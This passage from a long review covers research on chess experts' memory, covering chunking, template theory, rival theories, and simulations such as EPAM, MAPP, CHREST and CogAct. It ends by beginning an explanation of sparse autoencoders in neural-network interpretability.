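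Vicente and Wang described constraints in chess at five levels, which from lowest to highest are the board and its pieces, the ways pieces move, tactics, strategy, and the purpose of the game. Each level narrows what is likely at the level below. A master who sees that White is attacking on one side of the board can expect White's pieces to be massed there, and so has fewer possibilities to choose between when rebuilding the position. The hypothesis relates the structure of the material to the amount recalled, but does not describe the mental steps that connect them.

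Experts' small advantage on random positions seems to refute Vicente and Wang's hypothesis, but they replied that the positions were not completely random. Experimenters usually take the pieces from a real game and shuffle only their locations, so the board still has one king of each colour, no more than the usual number of knights, and perhaps both queens. Masters know which pieces are normally left after 20 moves, and this might help them recall an extra piece or so. Vicente and Wang proposed a cleaner test, choosing the pieces at random too. Their hypothesis predicted no advantage for experts on such boards, while the chunking theory still predicted a small one.

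Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, ran this test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. One of their fully random positions had three black knights and three white bishops. They calculated that only about one in 34 fully random positions would have exactly one king of each colour. Each player saw five positions of each type, for five seconds each.

| Pieces placed correctly | Grandmasters | Masters and experts | Class A and B | Class C and D |
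|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game positions | 83.7% | 61.3% | 55.1% | 40.1% |
| Shuffled positions | 18.3% | 17.0% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Fully random positions | 14.8% | 16.3% | 13.7% | 12.0% |

The correlation between rating and recall was 0.68 for game positions, 0.36 for shuffled positions and 0.34 for fully random ones, so choosing the pieces at random weakened the link with skill only slightly more than shuffling them did. After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters estimated that a grandmaster would recall about 1.25 more pieces from a fully random board than an average club player.

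They also checked several other explanations. Stronger players did no better on a test of visual memory for shapes, were no better with the computer mouse, and didn't place noticeably more pieces wrongly. They reported slightly less interest in the random positions than weaker players did.

This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that skill gives no advantage, but it comes from one experiment and the effect was small. The grandmasters recalled slightly less of the fully random positions than the group below them. Skill explained only about 10% of the variation in recall, and Gobet and Waters acknowledge that masters might simply identify individual pieces faster. Some players said they had concentrated on one part of the board, which would affect their scores regardless of what they had stored.

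Vicente and Wang could answer that even these boards contain constraints, such as the usual shapes of the pieces and the limit of one piece per square. Gobet and Waters reply that weak players know these facts just as well, so that knowledge can't explain why strong players do better. Simon and Gobet complain that the hypothesis lets its defenders decide what counts as a constraint after seeing the results. That seems a fair criticism of this defence, but not of the original prediction, which Vicente and Wang stated clearly enough for it to fail.

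Gobet and Waters also tested positions in which they had randomised a third or two thirds of the pieces, and the advantage of stronger players shrank as randomness increased, as both theories predict. Saariluoma found something similar with games that he dictated at one move every two seconds. After 15 moves, masters could locate the pieces almost perfectly, whether the moves came from a real game or were random but legal. When the moves could also break the rules, masters recalled less than 20%. Either theory can explain this result, because random legal moves obey the rules of chess and also disturb the starting position gradually, which leaves familiar groups in place for a while.

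Replying to critics in *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, Vicente (2000) argued that theories of mental processes had not met their own burden of proof, and called for a theory that gives equal weight to the person and the environment. The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Players learn chunks from formations that recur, and formations recur because the rules and aims of chess favour them. These constraints would then explain which patterns players can learn, and chunks would explain how they recognise those patterns in five seconds.

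### How far the scrambling test reaches

Grandmasters in Gobet and Waters's experiment led the weakest players by 44 percentage points on game positions but by only 6 on shuffled ones. Most of their lead therefore depended on something that shuffling destroys. But shuffling breaks up familiar groups, relations between pieces, recognisable openings and plans all at once. It also stops players from filling gaps with pieces in their usual places. The smaller lead therefore fits almost every theory in this dispute. Distinguishing between the theories requires examining the small advantage that remains after shuffling, or using a more selective change such as Saariluoma's hybrids.

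A drop in one group's score is even less informative by itself. The weakest players fell from 40% to 12%, although they presumably knew far fewer chunks than strong players. The larger drop among strong players on the same material points to expertise, and researchers who give scrambled boards to AI models need a similar comparison.

Some of the groups that players form on random boards are not stored chunks. In the mirror-image experiment, the largest run of quickly placed pieces on a random position averaged about four pieces at every skill level, and some runs reached six or seven. So many familiar groups of that size could not have appeared by chance. Gobet and Simon inspected the groups and concluded that players must also make up descriptions on the spot, such as "three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1".

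The 6-point lead on shuffled boards also doesn't measure the total contribution of small chunks. Shuffling destroys most familiar pairs as well as the larger formations, so small chunks could contribute much more on a normal board. Larger structures could too, but random boards lack them and so can't show how much they help. In *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, Lane and Chang argue that conceptual knowledge of chess accounts for part of the expert's advantage, in addition to familiar patterns.

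## Do experts store only small chunks, or larger and more abstract structures too?

Evidence for larger structures has to come from real positions, and much of it comes from experiments that strain short-term memory more than a single five-second look does. In Chase and Simon's original theory, a player who has just seen a board holds pointers to its chunks only in short-term memory, because learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Filling short-term memory with other material before the player rebuilds the board should therefore push those pointers out.

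### Remembering through an interruption

In 1976 the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and gave some of them another task during the wait. Gobet reports that the players took longer to place their first piece, but their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. People forget far more when experimenters use the same method with meaningless groups of three letters. Even interruptions that involved chess, such as naming the pieces in a different position, did not significantly impair recall.

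Frey and Adesman showed players two positions for eight seconds each, then had them count backwards aloud for up to 30 seconds. The players learned which position they had to rebuild only after the counting. They did almost as well as players who had seen only one position.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, asked players from class A to grandmaster to recall up to five positions, each shown for five seconds. With each extra position, players correctly recalled a smaller percentage of the pieces but more pieces in total. Most players could recall at most four or five positions with about 60% accuracy.

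A player who recalls 60% of the pieces on four 25-piece boards has remembered 60 pieces. Seven chunks of 2.5 pieces, the average for Chase and Simon's master, would hold only about 18. Even seven chunks of seven pieces, the largest size they thought likely, would hold only 49.

In another of Gobet and Simon's experiments, a master practised until he could recall nine boards with an average accuracy above 70%, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. The master was Gobet himself, according to Gong and colleagues. He had trained in a mnemonic technique, so his performance is weaker evidence about what ordinary chess practice produces.

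The original theory might still hold if masters knew much larger chunks and kept the largest one from each board, but a large arrangement of pieces rarely recurs exactly. Suppose twelve pieces always stand on the same squares in some type of position, while four others each have three usual squares. A player would need $3^4 = 81$ separate chunks to cover every version of those sixteen pieces, and another such set for every other type of position.

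### How a template works

Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. In the example above, one template with a twelve-piece core and four slots would replace all 81 chunks.

Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, show a template that their computer version of the theory learned from master games. Its core contains thirteen pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4, a white knight on c3, and a black bishop on g7. Its slots record either which piece stands on a particular square or where a particular type of piece stands. In the position they show, the program filled five slots with a white king on g1, a white rook on e1, a white bishop on f1, a black knight on d7, and a black pawn on b7, so one unit in short-term memory gave access to eighteen pieces.

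The theory describes what happens during a brief look as follows:

1. The player looks at one part of the board. A discrimination net, which is a branching series of tests about which piece stands on which square, leads from the pieces in view to a matching chunk in long-term memory.
2. A pointer to that chunk enters short-term memory, which takes about a twentieth of a second. If the chunk is a template, all the pieces in its core are now available.
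3. The player's eyes move on and meet pieces outside the core. If the template has a suitable slot, the player can store a piece there in about a quarter of a second.
4. A slot that the player has no time to fill may still hold a default value, such as the square where that piece usually stands.

Slots can also hold plans or typical moves. Players form templates for positions they have met very often, generally 10 to 15 moves into a familiar opening.

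The important difference from the original theory is how long it takes to store something new in long-term memory. Filling a slot in a template takes a quarter of a second, while learning a chunk takes eight seconds. A player who recognises a template can therefore store the details of a board almost at once, and then needs only one pointer to find them again. That pointer may survive an interruption, or the player may have time to learn another route to the template.

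The same account explains why most players stop at four or five boards. Short-term memory for visual material holds about three items, and learning new routes is slow. Players did better when Gobet and Simon left longer gaps between boards, as we would expect if the players used the time to learn routes. They also remembered the first and last boards best. The first board had the most time to enter long-term memory, and the pointer to the last was probably still in short-term memory.

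Gobet and Simon designed templates to explain these results, so the good fit is not a strong test of the theory. The theory also does not explain why players sometimes retrieve a position after its pointer should have left short-term memory. Gobet suggests that a template stays active for a while after use, but the computer version of the theory did not include this.

Varying the viewing time gives a more independent test. Gobet and Simon showed 20 players positions for between 1 and 60 seconds and fitted the percentage correct, $P$, with the curve

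$$P = 100 - B\,e^{-c(t-1)}$$

where $t$ is the viewing time in seconds, $100-B$ is the percentage recalled after one second, and $c$ measures how quickly the player picks up the rest. The last column of the table converts $c$ into the share of the missing pieces that each further second adds.

| | Recalled after 1 second | Share of the remainder gained per extra second |
|---|---|---|
| Masters, game positions | 71% | 35% |
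| Experts, game positions | 34% | 7% |
| Class A players, game positions | 25% | 3% |
| Masters, random positions | 19% | 2% |

Masters learned about as much from a game position in one second as experts did in ten. The masters' 35% is a rough figure because the curve fits their scores loosely, but the contrast with random positions is very large. This suggests that how fast masters absorb the locations of pieces depends on whether the position is of a kind they know, which is when templates should help.

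When Gobet and Simon switched off the slots in the computer version, its recall stayed at about 64% for all viewing times from two to ten seconds. With slots, it reached 84% at ten seconds, compared with 92% for the human masters. Slots therefore greatly improve the program's recall, but people might store details quickly in some other way.

### Two rival theories

Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of *long-term working memory* started from people who had trained themselves to remember digits. After long practice, some could repeat up to 100 digits read out at one per second. They used a *retrieval structure*, a set of cues they had prepared in long-term memory, and attached each new item to these cues. Ancient Roman orators memorised speeches in a similar way, by imagining each part at a different place along a familiar route.

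According to the theory, chess masters have a retrieval structure of this kind, a mental board of 64 squares with further links to patterns already in long-term memory. On this account, interruptions do little harm because the position is in long-term memory from the start. A template is also a retrieval structure, but it works for only one type of position, whereas the mental board would work for any.

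The best direct evidence for a mental board is Ericsson and Oliver's experiment with a single expert. He followed a 40-move game without seeing a board, spending about two seconds on each move. When asked afterwards what stood on a particular square, he answered in about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time.

He then memorised two positions. He took 2.4 seconds per answer when questions about the two came in random order, but 1.0 second when the experimenters finished one position before starting the other. Ericsson and James Staszewski concluded that the expert had one mental board, which could hold one position at a time. Gobet replies that switching between two templates would cause the same delay. Ericsson and Oliver did not test the expert on random positions, which might have distinguished between these explanations.

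A single mental board does not easily explain how players remember five positions in a row. Ericsson and Kintsch could point to the links with known patterns, but they did not say how quickly those links form or why most players can remember only about five positions. The mental board would also have to store up to 32 pieces in five seconds, or about 0.16 seconds for each, while the other memory experts Ericsson studied needed at least a second per item.

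Holding's *SEEK* theory (search, evaluation, knowledge) starts from how people play chess rather than how they remember positions. Holding argued that masters win because they search further ahead, judge the resulting positions better, and know more. In his view, they remember positions as variations on familiar types, as a by-product of that knowledge, and hold much of the knowledge in words.

The table shows where the theories disagree, using the predictions that Gobet draws from each.

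| | Template theory | Long-term working memory (mental board) | SEEK | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters' advantage on random positions | Small | Large | None | Small |
| Exchanging left and right | Lowers recall | No effect | No effect | Lowers recall |
| Masters' recall of endgames | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Main form of memory | Visual and spatial | Spatial | Largely verbal | Visual and spatial |

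The mental board explains recall poorly because it predicts better memory than people have. Even with a minute to study a random position, masters placed only about 17 of its 26 pieces correctly. *A computer model of chess memory* (Gobet, 1993) describes an early model with a mental board that could store any piece on any square. The model recalled 7.8 pieces from random positions, while people recalled about four. Swapping left and right also made no difference to the model's recall unless Gobet stopped it from using the mental board.

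The main problem with SEEK's account of memory is its emphasis on words. In a 1995 study, Trevor Robbins and colleagues gave players a second task to do while they looked at a position. A verbal task barely affected recall, but a visual and spatial one reduced it by more than two thirds.

Its prediction about search has also had limited support. Charness tested a player, DH, twice, nine years apart. In that time DH's rating rose from about 1600 to just over 2400, but his searches became no larger or deeper, and he considered fewer candidate moves and chose more quickly. This is only one player, and Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, accept from other studies that stronger players look slightly further ahead on average.

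They also accept two of Holding's criticisms of the original chunking theory, that its chunks were too small and that it made storage in long-term memory too slow. Templates are largely a response to those criticisms. SEEK's idea that masters remember one general description of each board is also close to the idea that they remember one template.

Gobet compares the theories on thirteen kinds of evidence and judges that template theory explains twelve and partly explains the other. He helped devise the theory, and many of the results came before it, so his tally is somewhat weaker evidence in its favor. The case against a literal mental board still seems strong. SEEK is harder to judge because Holding described its memory processes only in general terms.

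### Pieces on squares, or threats and plans?

A template is larger than an ordinary chunk, but its core still consists of particular pieces on particular squares. Some of what chess players know does not fit that form. For example, a "bad bishop" is one hindered by several of its own pawns standing on squares of its colour. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, an article on Lane and Chang's research, shows two boards that each have a bad bishop but no visible pattern in common. An expert can see that the two are alike, which is hard to explain by a shared group of pieces.

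Alexandre Linhares and his colleagues have argued that such abstract relations are central to how experts remember positions. Gong and colleagues describe the exchange that followed. In 2007 Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract similarity. Merim Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players did so because they were instructed to. Linhares and Brum answered that novices could not do it even when asked. That reply shows that experts have abstract knowledge, but not that they use it when they have five seconds to memorise a board.

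Linhares and Freitas then examined the relations between pieces within a chunk. Like Chase and Simon, they found much the same pattern in stronger and weaker players, and they concluded that chunks hold very little information about chess. Peter Lane and Gobet agreed about the pattern, but took it to mean that all players build their memories from "the same perceptual building blocks". Players could share those blocks and still differ in how many larger groups they have learned.

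In a further study, Linhares and colleagues showed players each position for five seconds, had them rebuild it, and repeated the cycle. Players of different skill levels made different kinds of errors, and the clearest difference was in the attacks missing from the rebuilt board. This fits the idea that strong players remember threats. However, a player who forgets a bishop also leaves out its attacks, so missing pieces could also explain the missing attacks.

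Gong and colleagues tested people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves, and who were therefore very unlikely to have stored any chess formations. Yet neighbouring pieces in their chunks shared an average of 2.66 of Chase and Simon's five relations, almost as many as the 2.81 for rated players. Anyone can notice that two pieces are close together or share a colour or shape.

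The groups differed when Gong and colleagues counted only attacks and defences. Rated players averaged 0.47 of these relations between successive pieces in a chunk, and non-players averaged 0.23. About 63% of the players' chunks contained at least one, compared with 36% of the non-players' chunks. So knowing chess affects which pieces people group together, though Gong and colleagues found no significant link between these relations and rating among the players.

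They also found that rated players were more likely to change the order in which they placed a chunk's pieces from one attempt to the next. This might mean that players store a chunk as a flexible structure rather than a fixed sequence. But the rated players' chunks were also larger, and larger chunks have more possible orders (six for three pieces, 120 for five).

Some experiments show that general ideas help people to memorise a position. Nancy Cooke and colleagues gave players a description of a position either before or after showing it to them, and the description helped more when it came first. According to template theory, this is because the description leads the player to a suitable template, which leaves more time to fill its slots. The result would also fit a theory in which players store the idea itself and use it to decide where to look.

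In another experiment, Lane and Robertson had some players count the pieces on light and dark squares while others judged the position and looked for the best move. Those who counted remembered less, but the difference disappeared when players knew that a memory test was coming. How players take in a position apparently depends on what they expect to do with it.

Charness reached a similar view in a commentary on the Linhares dispute, proposing that skilled players use different representations for different tasks. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. In quick recall, players rely heavily on the locations of pieces, as the mirror-image and half-square experiments showed. They also know ideas such as the bad bishop, which they can apply to very different positions. Several templates might lead to the same idea, but that would still leave unexplained how a player recognises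 a bad bishop in an unfamiliar position.

### How far recall explains playing strength

Strong players recall more, but recalling every piece on the board is a different task from choosing a good move. In Gobet and Waters's experiment, rating and recall had a correlation of 0.68, so they shared about 46% of their variation. This does not show that better memory causes better play, since years of practice could improve both.

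Among Gong and colleagues' rated players, whose ratings ranged from 411 to 2166, the size of a player's largest chunk accounted for 22% of the variation in rating. Adding the number of pieces recalled and the other chunk measures did not explain significantly more of the variation.

That figure probably understates the link. The size of a player's largest chunk on one board correlated only weakly with its size on another (0.29), so an average of just two boards is still noisy. The sample also included no masters, so it provides little evidence about what separates masters from grandmasters.

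The player DH already had close to perfect recall when his rating was about 1600, and his recall was perfect when he had passed 2400. By the Elo formula, the later DH should score about 0.99 points per game against his younger self, but his recall score had almost no room to rise. His chunks became larger and fewer, so chunk size tracked his progress better than the number of pieces he recalled correctly.

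Recall also appears to begin improving early. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study in which beginners rebuilt forty boards and did better on real positions than on nonsense ones. Beginners with higher estimated ratings recalled real positions more accurately, but they also did better on a visual working memory test unrelated to chess. Some of the link between recall and skill among beginners may therefore come from general visual memory. Gobet and Waters tested a more experienced group and found no such visual memory advantage among its stronger players.

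In a 1982 study, Holding and Reynolds tried to separate memory from thinking. They showed random positions for a few seconds to players ranging from novice to expert, and skill made no difference to how much the players recalled. But when the players searched for the best move in the same positions, the stronger ones did better. Holding took this as evidence that skill lies in search and evaluation.

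Gobet and Simon reply that a player recognises patterns throughout the search. Each imagined move produces a new position, which may contain familiar patterns even if the first one did not, and those patterns suggest further moves. Chase and Simon described this process in 1973, so the idea predates the objection. But it also means that a memory test on the starting position can measure only part of what recognition contributes to a player's choice. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet adds that templates may let players look ahead from one type of position to another, as well as from move to move.

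Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared how often top grandmasters blundered in faster and slower games. The faster games came from six years of a tournament in Monaco, and the slower ones were between the same players. They counted a move as a blunder if a computer rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. Gobet reports their results in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

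| | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical games | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid games | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold games, played without sight of the pieces | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst considered the increase in blunders from classical to rapid games substantial, and concluded that calculating ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In rapid games, players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36% more blunders, or about one extra in every 550 moves. He argued that if their strength depended mainly on how many positions they could examine, such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders than it did.

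Neither theory had predicted a figure in advance, so there was no agreed standard for what counted as a large increase. The count also leaves out smaller errors, which Gobet thinks decide more games at this level. More seriously, the comparison separates fast from slow thinking rather than recognition from search, because a grandmaster can still calculate in 30 seconds and can recognise more patterns in three minutes.

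Gong and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment. Players would first choose a move and then, as in de Groot's original studies, recall the position. Researchers could then compare the pieces each player remembered with the move they chose, to see whether the groups in the player's memory are the ones the decision depended on.

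## How do simulated learners build up chunks from practice?

Recall experiments test players who have already done most of their learning. To explain how chunks get into memory, Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote computer programs that start with no stored chess patterns, scan positions from master games, and then take the same recall tests as people. A programmer has to specify details that a theory in words can leave vague, such as how long it takes to store a chunk.

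### How a discrimination net grows

The chess programs descend from EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which Simon and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum developed to explain how people memorise lists of meaningless letter groups. According to Bennett and Gobet (2025, *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*), EPAM reproduced several features of human learning. For example, it made more errors when the items on a list were similar, and it recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

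EPAM's long-term memory is a discrimination net, like the one in template theory. The program sorts a new pattern through the net until no more tests apply, then compares the pattern with the chunk stored there. If the chunk is correct but incomplete, the program adds detail to it. If the chunk conflicts with the pattern, the program adds a new branch with a test that will separate them next time.

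Suppose the program meets White's castled king four times. (The example is slightly simplified, since the program may add only one piece at a time.)

1. The net is empty, so the program adds a first branch with the test "Is there a white pawn on f2?" The branch leads to a chunk with nothing in it yet.
2. The same formation appears in another game. It passes the test and reaches the empty chunk, and the program fills in the pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
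3. The formation appears again. The three stored pawns match, but the king and rook are missing, so the program adds a king on g1 and a rook on f1.
4. In the next game, White has moved the pawn from h2 to h3. The formation passes the f2 test and reaches the stored chunk, which has a pawn on h2. This is a conflict, so the program adds a branch below the chunk with the test "Is there a white pawn on h3?" and starts a new chunk there.

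The program now has separate places for two versions of the castled king. It gets more chances to fill in formations that recur often, so common groups of pieces become fuller chunks without anyone marking them as important.

After the third game, the chunk contains five pieces but the net tests for only one of them. If a later position has a pawn on f2 and an uncastled king on e1, the program can reach the same chunk and put the king on g1 by mistake. Gobet and Simon give this as the main reason their own chess program puts pieces on wrong squares.

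EPAM also has fixed limits, which Gobet lists as about 10 milliseconds for each test, about 8 seconds to learn a new chunk, and about seven chunks in short-term memory. These values make recognition fast and learning slow. If every test had two outcomes, 16 tests could distinguish 65,536 chunks in about 0.16 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time needed to learn one chunk.

### MAPP and the estimate of 50,000 chunks

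In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin applied these ideas to chess in a program called MAPP. It combined a net like EPAM's with parts of an earlier program that simulated how players look at a board. MAPP searched a position for familiar groups of pieces, put a pointer to each group in short-term memory, and used the pointers to rebuild the board. Gobet reports that MAPP recalled less than masters but more than class A players, and that it placed the same groups as people did.

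Simon and Gilmartin then extrapolated from MAPP's results and estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks would explain a grandmaster's recall. Later writers usually quote 50,000. Simon and Chase pointed out that a competent speaker of English knows a similar number of words.

The range is so wide partly because recall improves slowly as the number of chunks grows. Gobet and Simon fitted curves to the scores of CHREST, the program that followed MAPP. On those curves, after seeing a game position for five seconds, CHREST recalled about 35% of it with 500 chunks, 56% with 10,000, and 86% with 300,000. Each tenfold increase in chunks added 16 to 20 percentage points. At that rate, aiming for the 93% recalled by de Groot's grandmaster instead of the 81% recalled by Chase and Simon's master would raise the estimated number of chunks four- or fivefold.

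Holding's much lower estimate of the number of chunks assumed that one chunk could serve for both colours and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon reply that MAPP already treated identical white and black formations as one chunk, so the estimate of 50,000 already included the saving from colour. Their mirror-image experiment is evidence against one chunk serving anywhere on the board. These are good replies to the case for a lower number, but they don't independently confirm 50,000.

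Later estimates are higher. Bennett and Gobet write that research has shown experts need more than 300,000 chunks. This claim is too strong if it rests on CHREST's largest net, which had 300,000. Gobet and Simon chose that size because it brought the program's recall roughly to masters' level, and they acknowledge having no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters know. The number also depends on what the program counts as a chunk. In the example above, two castled-king positions that differ by one pawn move count as two chunks.

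Simon and Chase also argued that learning so many patterns takes at least ten years. At eight seconds each, creating 50,000 chunks would take only 111 hours, and 300,000 would take 667, so this explains only a small part of the ten years. That estimate may still be right, because filling in the chunks would take longer and players cannot spend every second of practice storing something new. Gobet adds that experts must also learn templates, suitable moves, and the links between all of these.

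### CHREST and the making of templates

CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures) adds a simulated eye and templates to the earlier design. Each time the eye rests on a square, the program takes in everything up to two squares away, an area that easily fits a castled king, and sorts those pieces through its net. The largest chunk found so far then guides the eye towards a square that the net could test next. Without such guidance, the eye may move to a conspicuous piece, follow an attack or defence, or visit an unexplored part of the board.

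CHREST's short-term memory holds three visual chunks. Creating a chunk takes eight seconds, while adding detail to an existing one takes two. Given enough time, the program can also join two chunks into a larger one.

CHREST turns a chunk into a template when the branches below it keep varying in one detail. Suppose the castled-king chunk has four branches below it, which test for a white knight on f3, e2, d2 and c3. Because more than three branches test for the same type of piece, CHREST can create a slot for the white knight's location. It can also create a slot for a particular square if more than three branches test what stands there. Gobet and Simon also require the chunk to have at least five pieces, and they describe the branch threshold as arbitrary.

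All of CHREST's tests check which piece stands on which square. The program can follow an attack with its simulated eye, but it cannot store a test for "attack on the king". Gobet and Simon accept that people presumably also test for threats and plans. CHREST therefore models the location-based part of chess memory, and it cannot group two different positions on the basis that both contain a bad bishop.

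### How well CHREST matches people

Gobet and Simon trained CHREST on several thousand positions from masters' games and stopped at three sizes to represent class A players, experts and masters. They then tested each version on 50 new game positions and 50 random ones, with viewing times from 1 to 60 seconds. The table compares the results with those of the 20 players described earlier. The first two rows come from the fitted curves, and the others are averages over the viewing times.

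| | Class A players | 500 chunks | Experts | 10,000 chunks | Masters | 300,000 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after 1 second, game positions | 25% | 30% | 34% | 44% | 71% | 55% |
| Recall after 1 second, random positions | 9% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Pieces in largest chunk, game positions | 7.6 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 19.6 |
| Chunks per game position | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
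| Pieces on wrong squares, game positions | 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The program reproduces the main effects of skill on recall for both kinds of position, although only the size of its net differs between skill levels. Its main failure is that masters recall far more in the first second than the program does with its largest net. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters may have more chunks or templates than the program does.

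Masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than class A players do, but CHREST makes more of these mistakes with its largest net than with its smallest. Gobet and Simon think that weaker players have more pieces left over and try to place them anyway, while CHREST does not guess. This is plausible, but the program would need an additional mechanism to reproduce the guessing.

Gobet and Simon used a simpler version of CHREST in their mirror-image study, and tested it repeatedly as its net grew to 70,000 chunks. It recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions and 63.2% when the two sides were exchanged. Recall fell to 53.3% when left and right were exchanged, and to 52.5% with both changes. Left-right reflection therefore lowered the program's recall by an average of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the human players.

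The program lost accuracy because its chunks specify particular squares, and reflected formations are rare. In a database of 10,500 games, for example, White's king was in the three right-hand columns after 20 moves in 82% of them and in the three left-hand columns in only 10%.

The close match between 11.4 and 10.3 is good evidence that storing pieces by location can produce a loss of the right size, but weaker evidence about how the loss depends on skill. The program's loss stopped growing at about 2,500 chunks, while human masters still had a larger loss than experts, although there were only five masters. This version of CHREST also received credit for a piece if any recognised chunk contained it, with no penalty for wrong placements, so its overall scores are hard to compare with people's.

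### What the fit is worth

A program with many adjustable settings can match data without working the way people do. The most important setting here is the size of the net. Gobet and Simon chose the three sizes from how much players recalled of game and random positions after five seconds, so the program's agreement with people at five seconds is partly a result of that choice. Its performance at other viewing times and the size of its chunks are better tests.

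The time limits are more convincing because researchers had estimated them from experiments on verbal learning before using them in these chess simulations, so Gobet and Simon could not freely choose an eight-second learning time to suit their chess players. Still, some values vary across the family of programs. Short-term memory held about seven chunks in the original theory and three in CHREST. Gobet gives about one second for adding detail to a chunk, while the later CHREST simulations use two.

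Some of the evidence for CHREST comes from results it was not built to match. The program's memory limit correctly predicted the small number of chunks that Gobet and Clarkson later counted in most of their recall tests. Gobet also reports that a version of CHREST reproduced players' eye movements in considerable detail. CHREST matched the course of learning less closely. Two people who knew almost nothing about chess practised memorising positions over fifteen sessions. The program reproduced the general shape of their improvement, but it learned more slowly and formed smaller chunks than they did.

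The simulations show that a fairly simple learning procedure can produce much of the expert's recall advantage. They make the theory easier to refute, since a program produces a specific number for every condition. They cannot establish that players store chunks in a discrimination net, because a different procedure that learned the same frequent formations might do equally well.

### Newer models of chunk learning

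Bennett and Gobet provide some evidence for that last possibility. Their program, CogAct, learns as EPAM does, by adding branches and adding detail, and it also links chunks to names. They gave it raw text from six authors, piano music by four composers, and chess positions from the French and Sicilian openings, then had it label new material.

CogAct correctly identified the author of 41 of 60 texts (guessing would get about 10), the composer of 42 of 60 pieces (guessing would get 15), and the chess opening about 85% of the time (guessing would get 50%). An earlier version of CHREST did about as well on the same kind of chess task, but it relied on features that a strong player had designed by hand. CogAct used about 3,000 chess chunks and no hand-designed features.

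This result is weak evidence about the chunks that players use to recall a board. Bennett and Gobet fed CogAct one row of the board at a time to keep its chunks from growing too large. A castled king and the pawns in front of it occupy two rows, so CogAct could not have learned them as one chunk. Telling two openings apart also requires much less knowledge of a position than rebuilding it from memory.

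Bennett and Gobet also tested how closely CogAct could imitate particular people. Six piano students listed the works they knew, then guessed the composers of short excerpts, about 120 in total. Bennett and Gobet trained a separate copy of CogAct and a separate artificial neural network on each student's list. CogAct's first choice matched the student's in 48 cases, and the network's did in 51. CogAct matched both the first and second choices, in order, 15 times, and the network did so 11 times.

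Two very different learners therefore imitated the students about equally well. Bennett and Gobet suggest that any sufficiently powerful procedure will do this, because it will learn the same regularities from the same material. They think its details matter mainly for finer evidence, such as response times and patterns of errors. That makes CHREST's trouble with wrong placements more informative than its success with overall recall.

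*From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (Wu, 2025) describes another recent model, a hierarchical chunking model that divides a sequence into the chunks it already has and merges those that keep occurring together into larger ones. Shuchen Wu also led the work on population chunks in neural networks, so this model connects the psychology of chunking with that method.

In the sequence A B C A B D A B C, for example, the most common pair of neighbours is A followed by B, which occurs three times, so a learner can merge them into a chunk AB. The sequence then reads AB C AB D AB C. The most common pair is now AB followed by C, and merging again gives ABC. Byte-pair encoding, a text compression method, also repeatedly replaces a frequent pair with a single new symbol.

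EPAM and Wu's model would both tend to learn recurring formations, but by different procedures. EPAM changes its net when a pattern differs from a stored chunk, so a single unusual position can create a new branch. Wu's model merges frequent pairs, so it forms a chunk only after its parts have appeared together several times. Neither procedure resembles the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

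In a reaction-time experiment, Wu found that people adapted to the chunks in a sequence, trading accuracy against speed. This supports the idea that people learn recurring groups through practice, although a sequence of responses is much simpler than a chessboard.

Wu also extended the model to learn variables. If several chunks appear in similar contexts, the model treats them as alternative values of one variable, which it can build into a larger chunk. In the sequence above, C and D both follow AB, so the model could learn "AB, then either C or D". This is close to a template with one slot, but CHREST creates a slot when several branches below the same chunk test for the same kind of detail, whereas Wu's model relies on similar contexts.

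## How do interpretability methods find reusable units inside a network?

CHREST stores its chunks in a net that a researcher can inspect branch by branch. Training a neural network by gradient descent produces only a very large set of weights, so researchers have to identify the network's units themselves, usually from recordings of its activity.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the larger network uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has neurons, the directions in the sum should be the features present in the current input.

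Let $x$ be an activation, a list of $d$ numbers from one layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, write the calculation as

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

1. The *encoder* multiplies the activation by a table of weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds constants. This gives every feature in the dictionary a score.
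2. The *sparsity rule*, TopK, keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The list $z$ then says which features are active and how strongly.
3. The *decoder* holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

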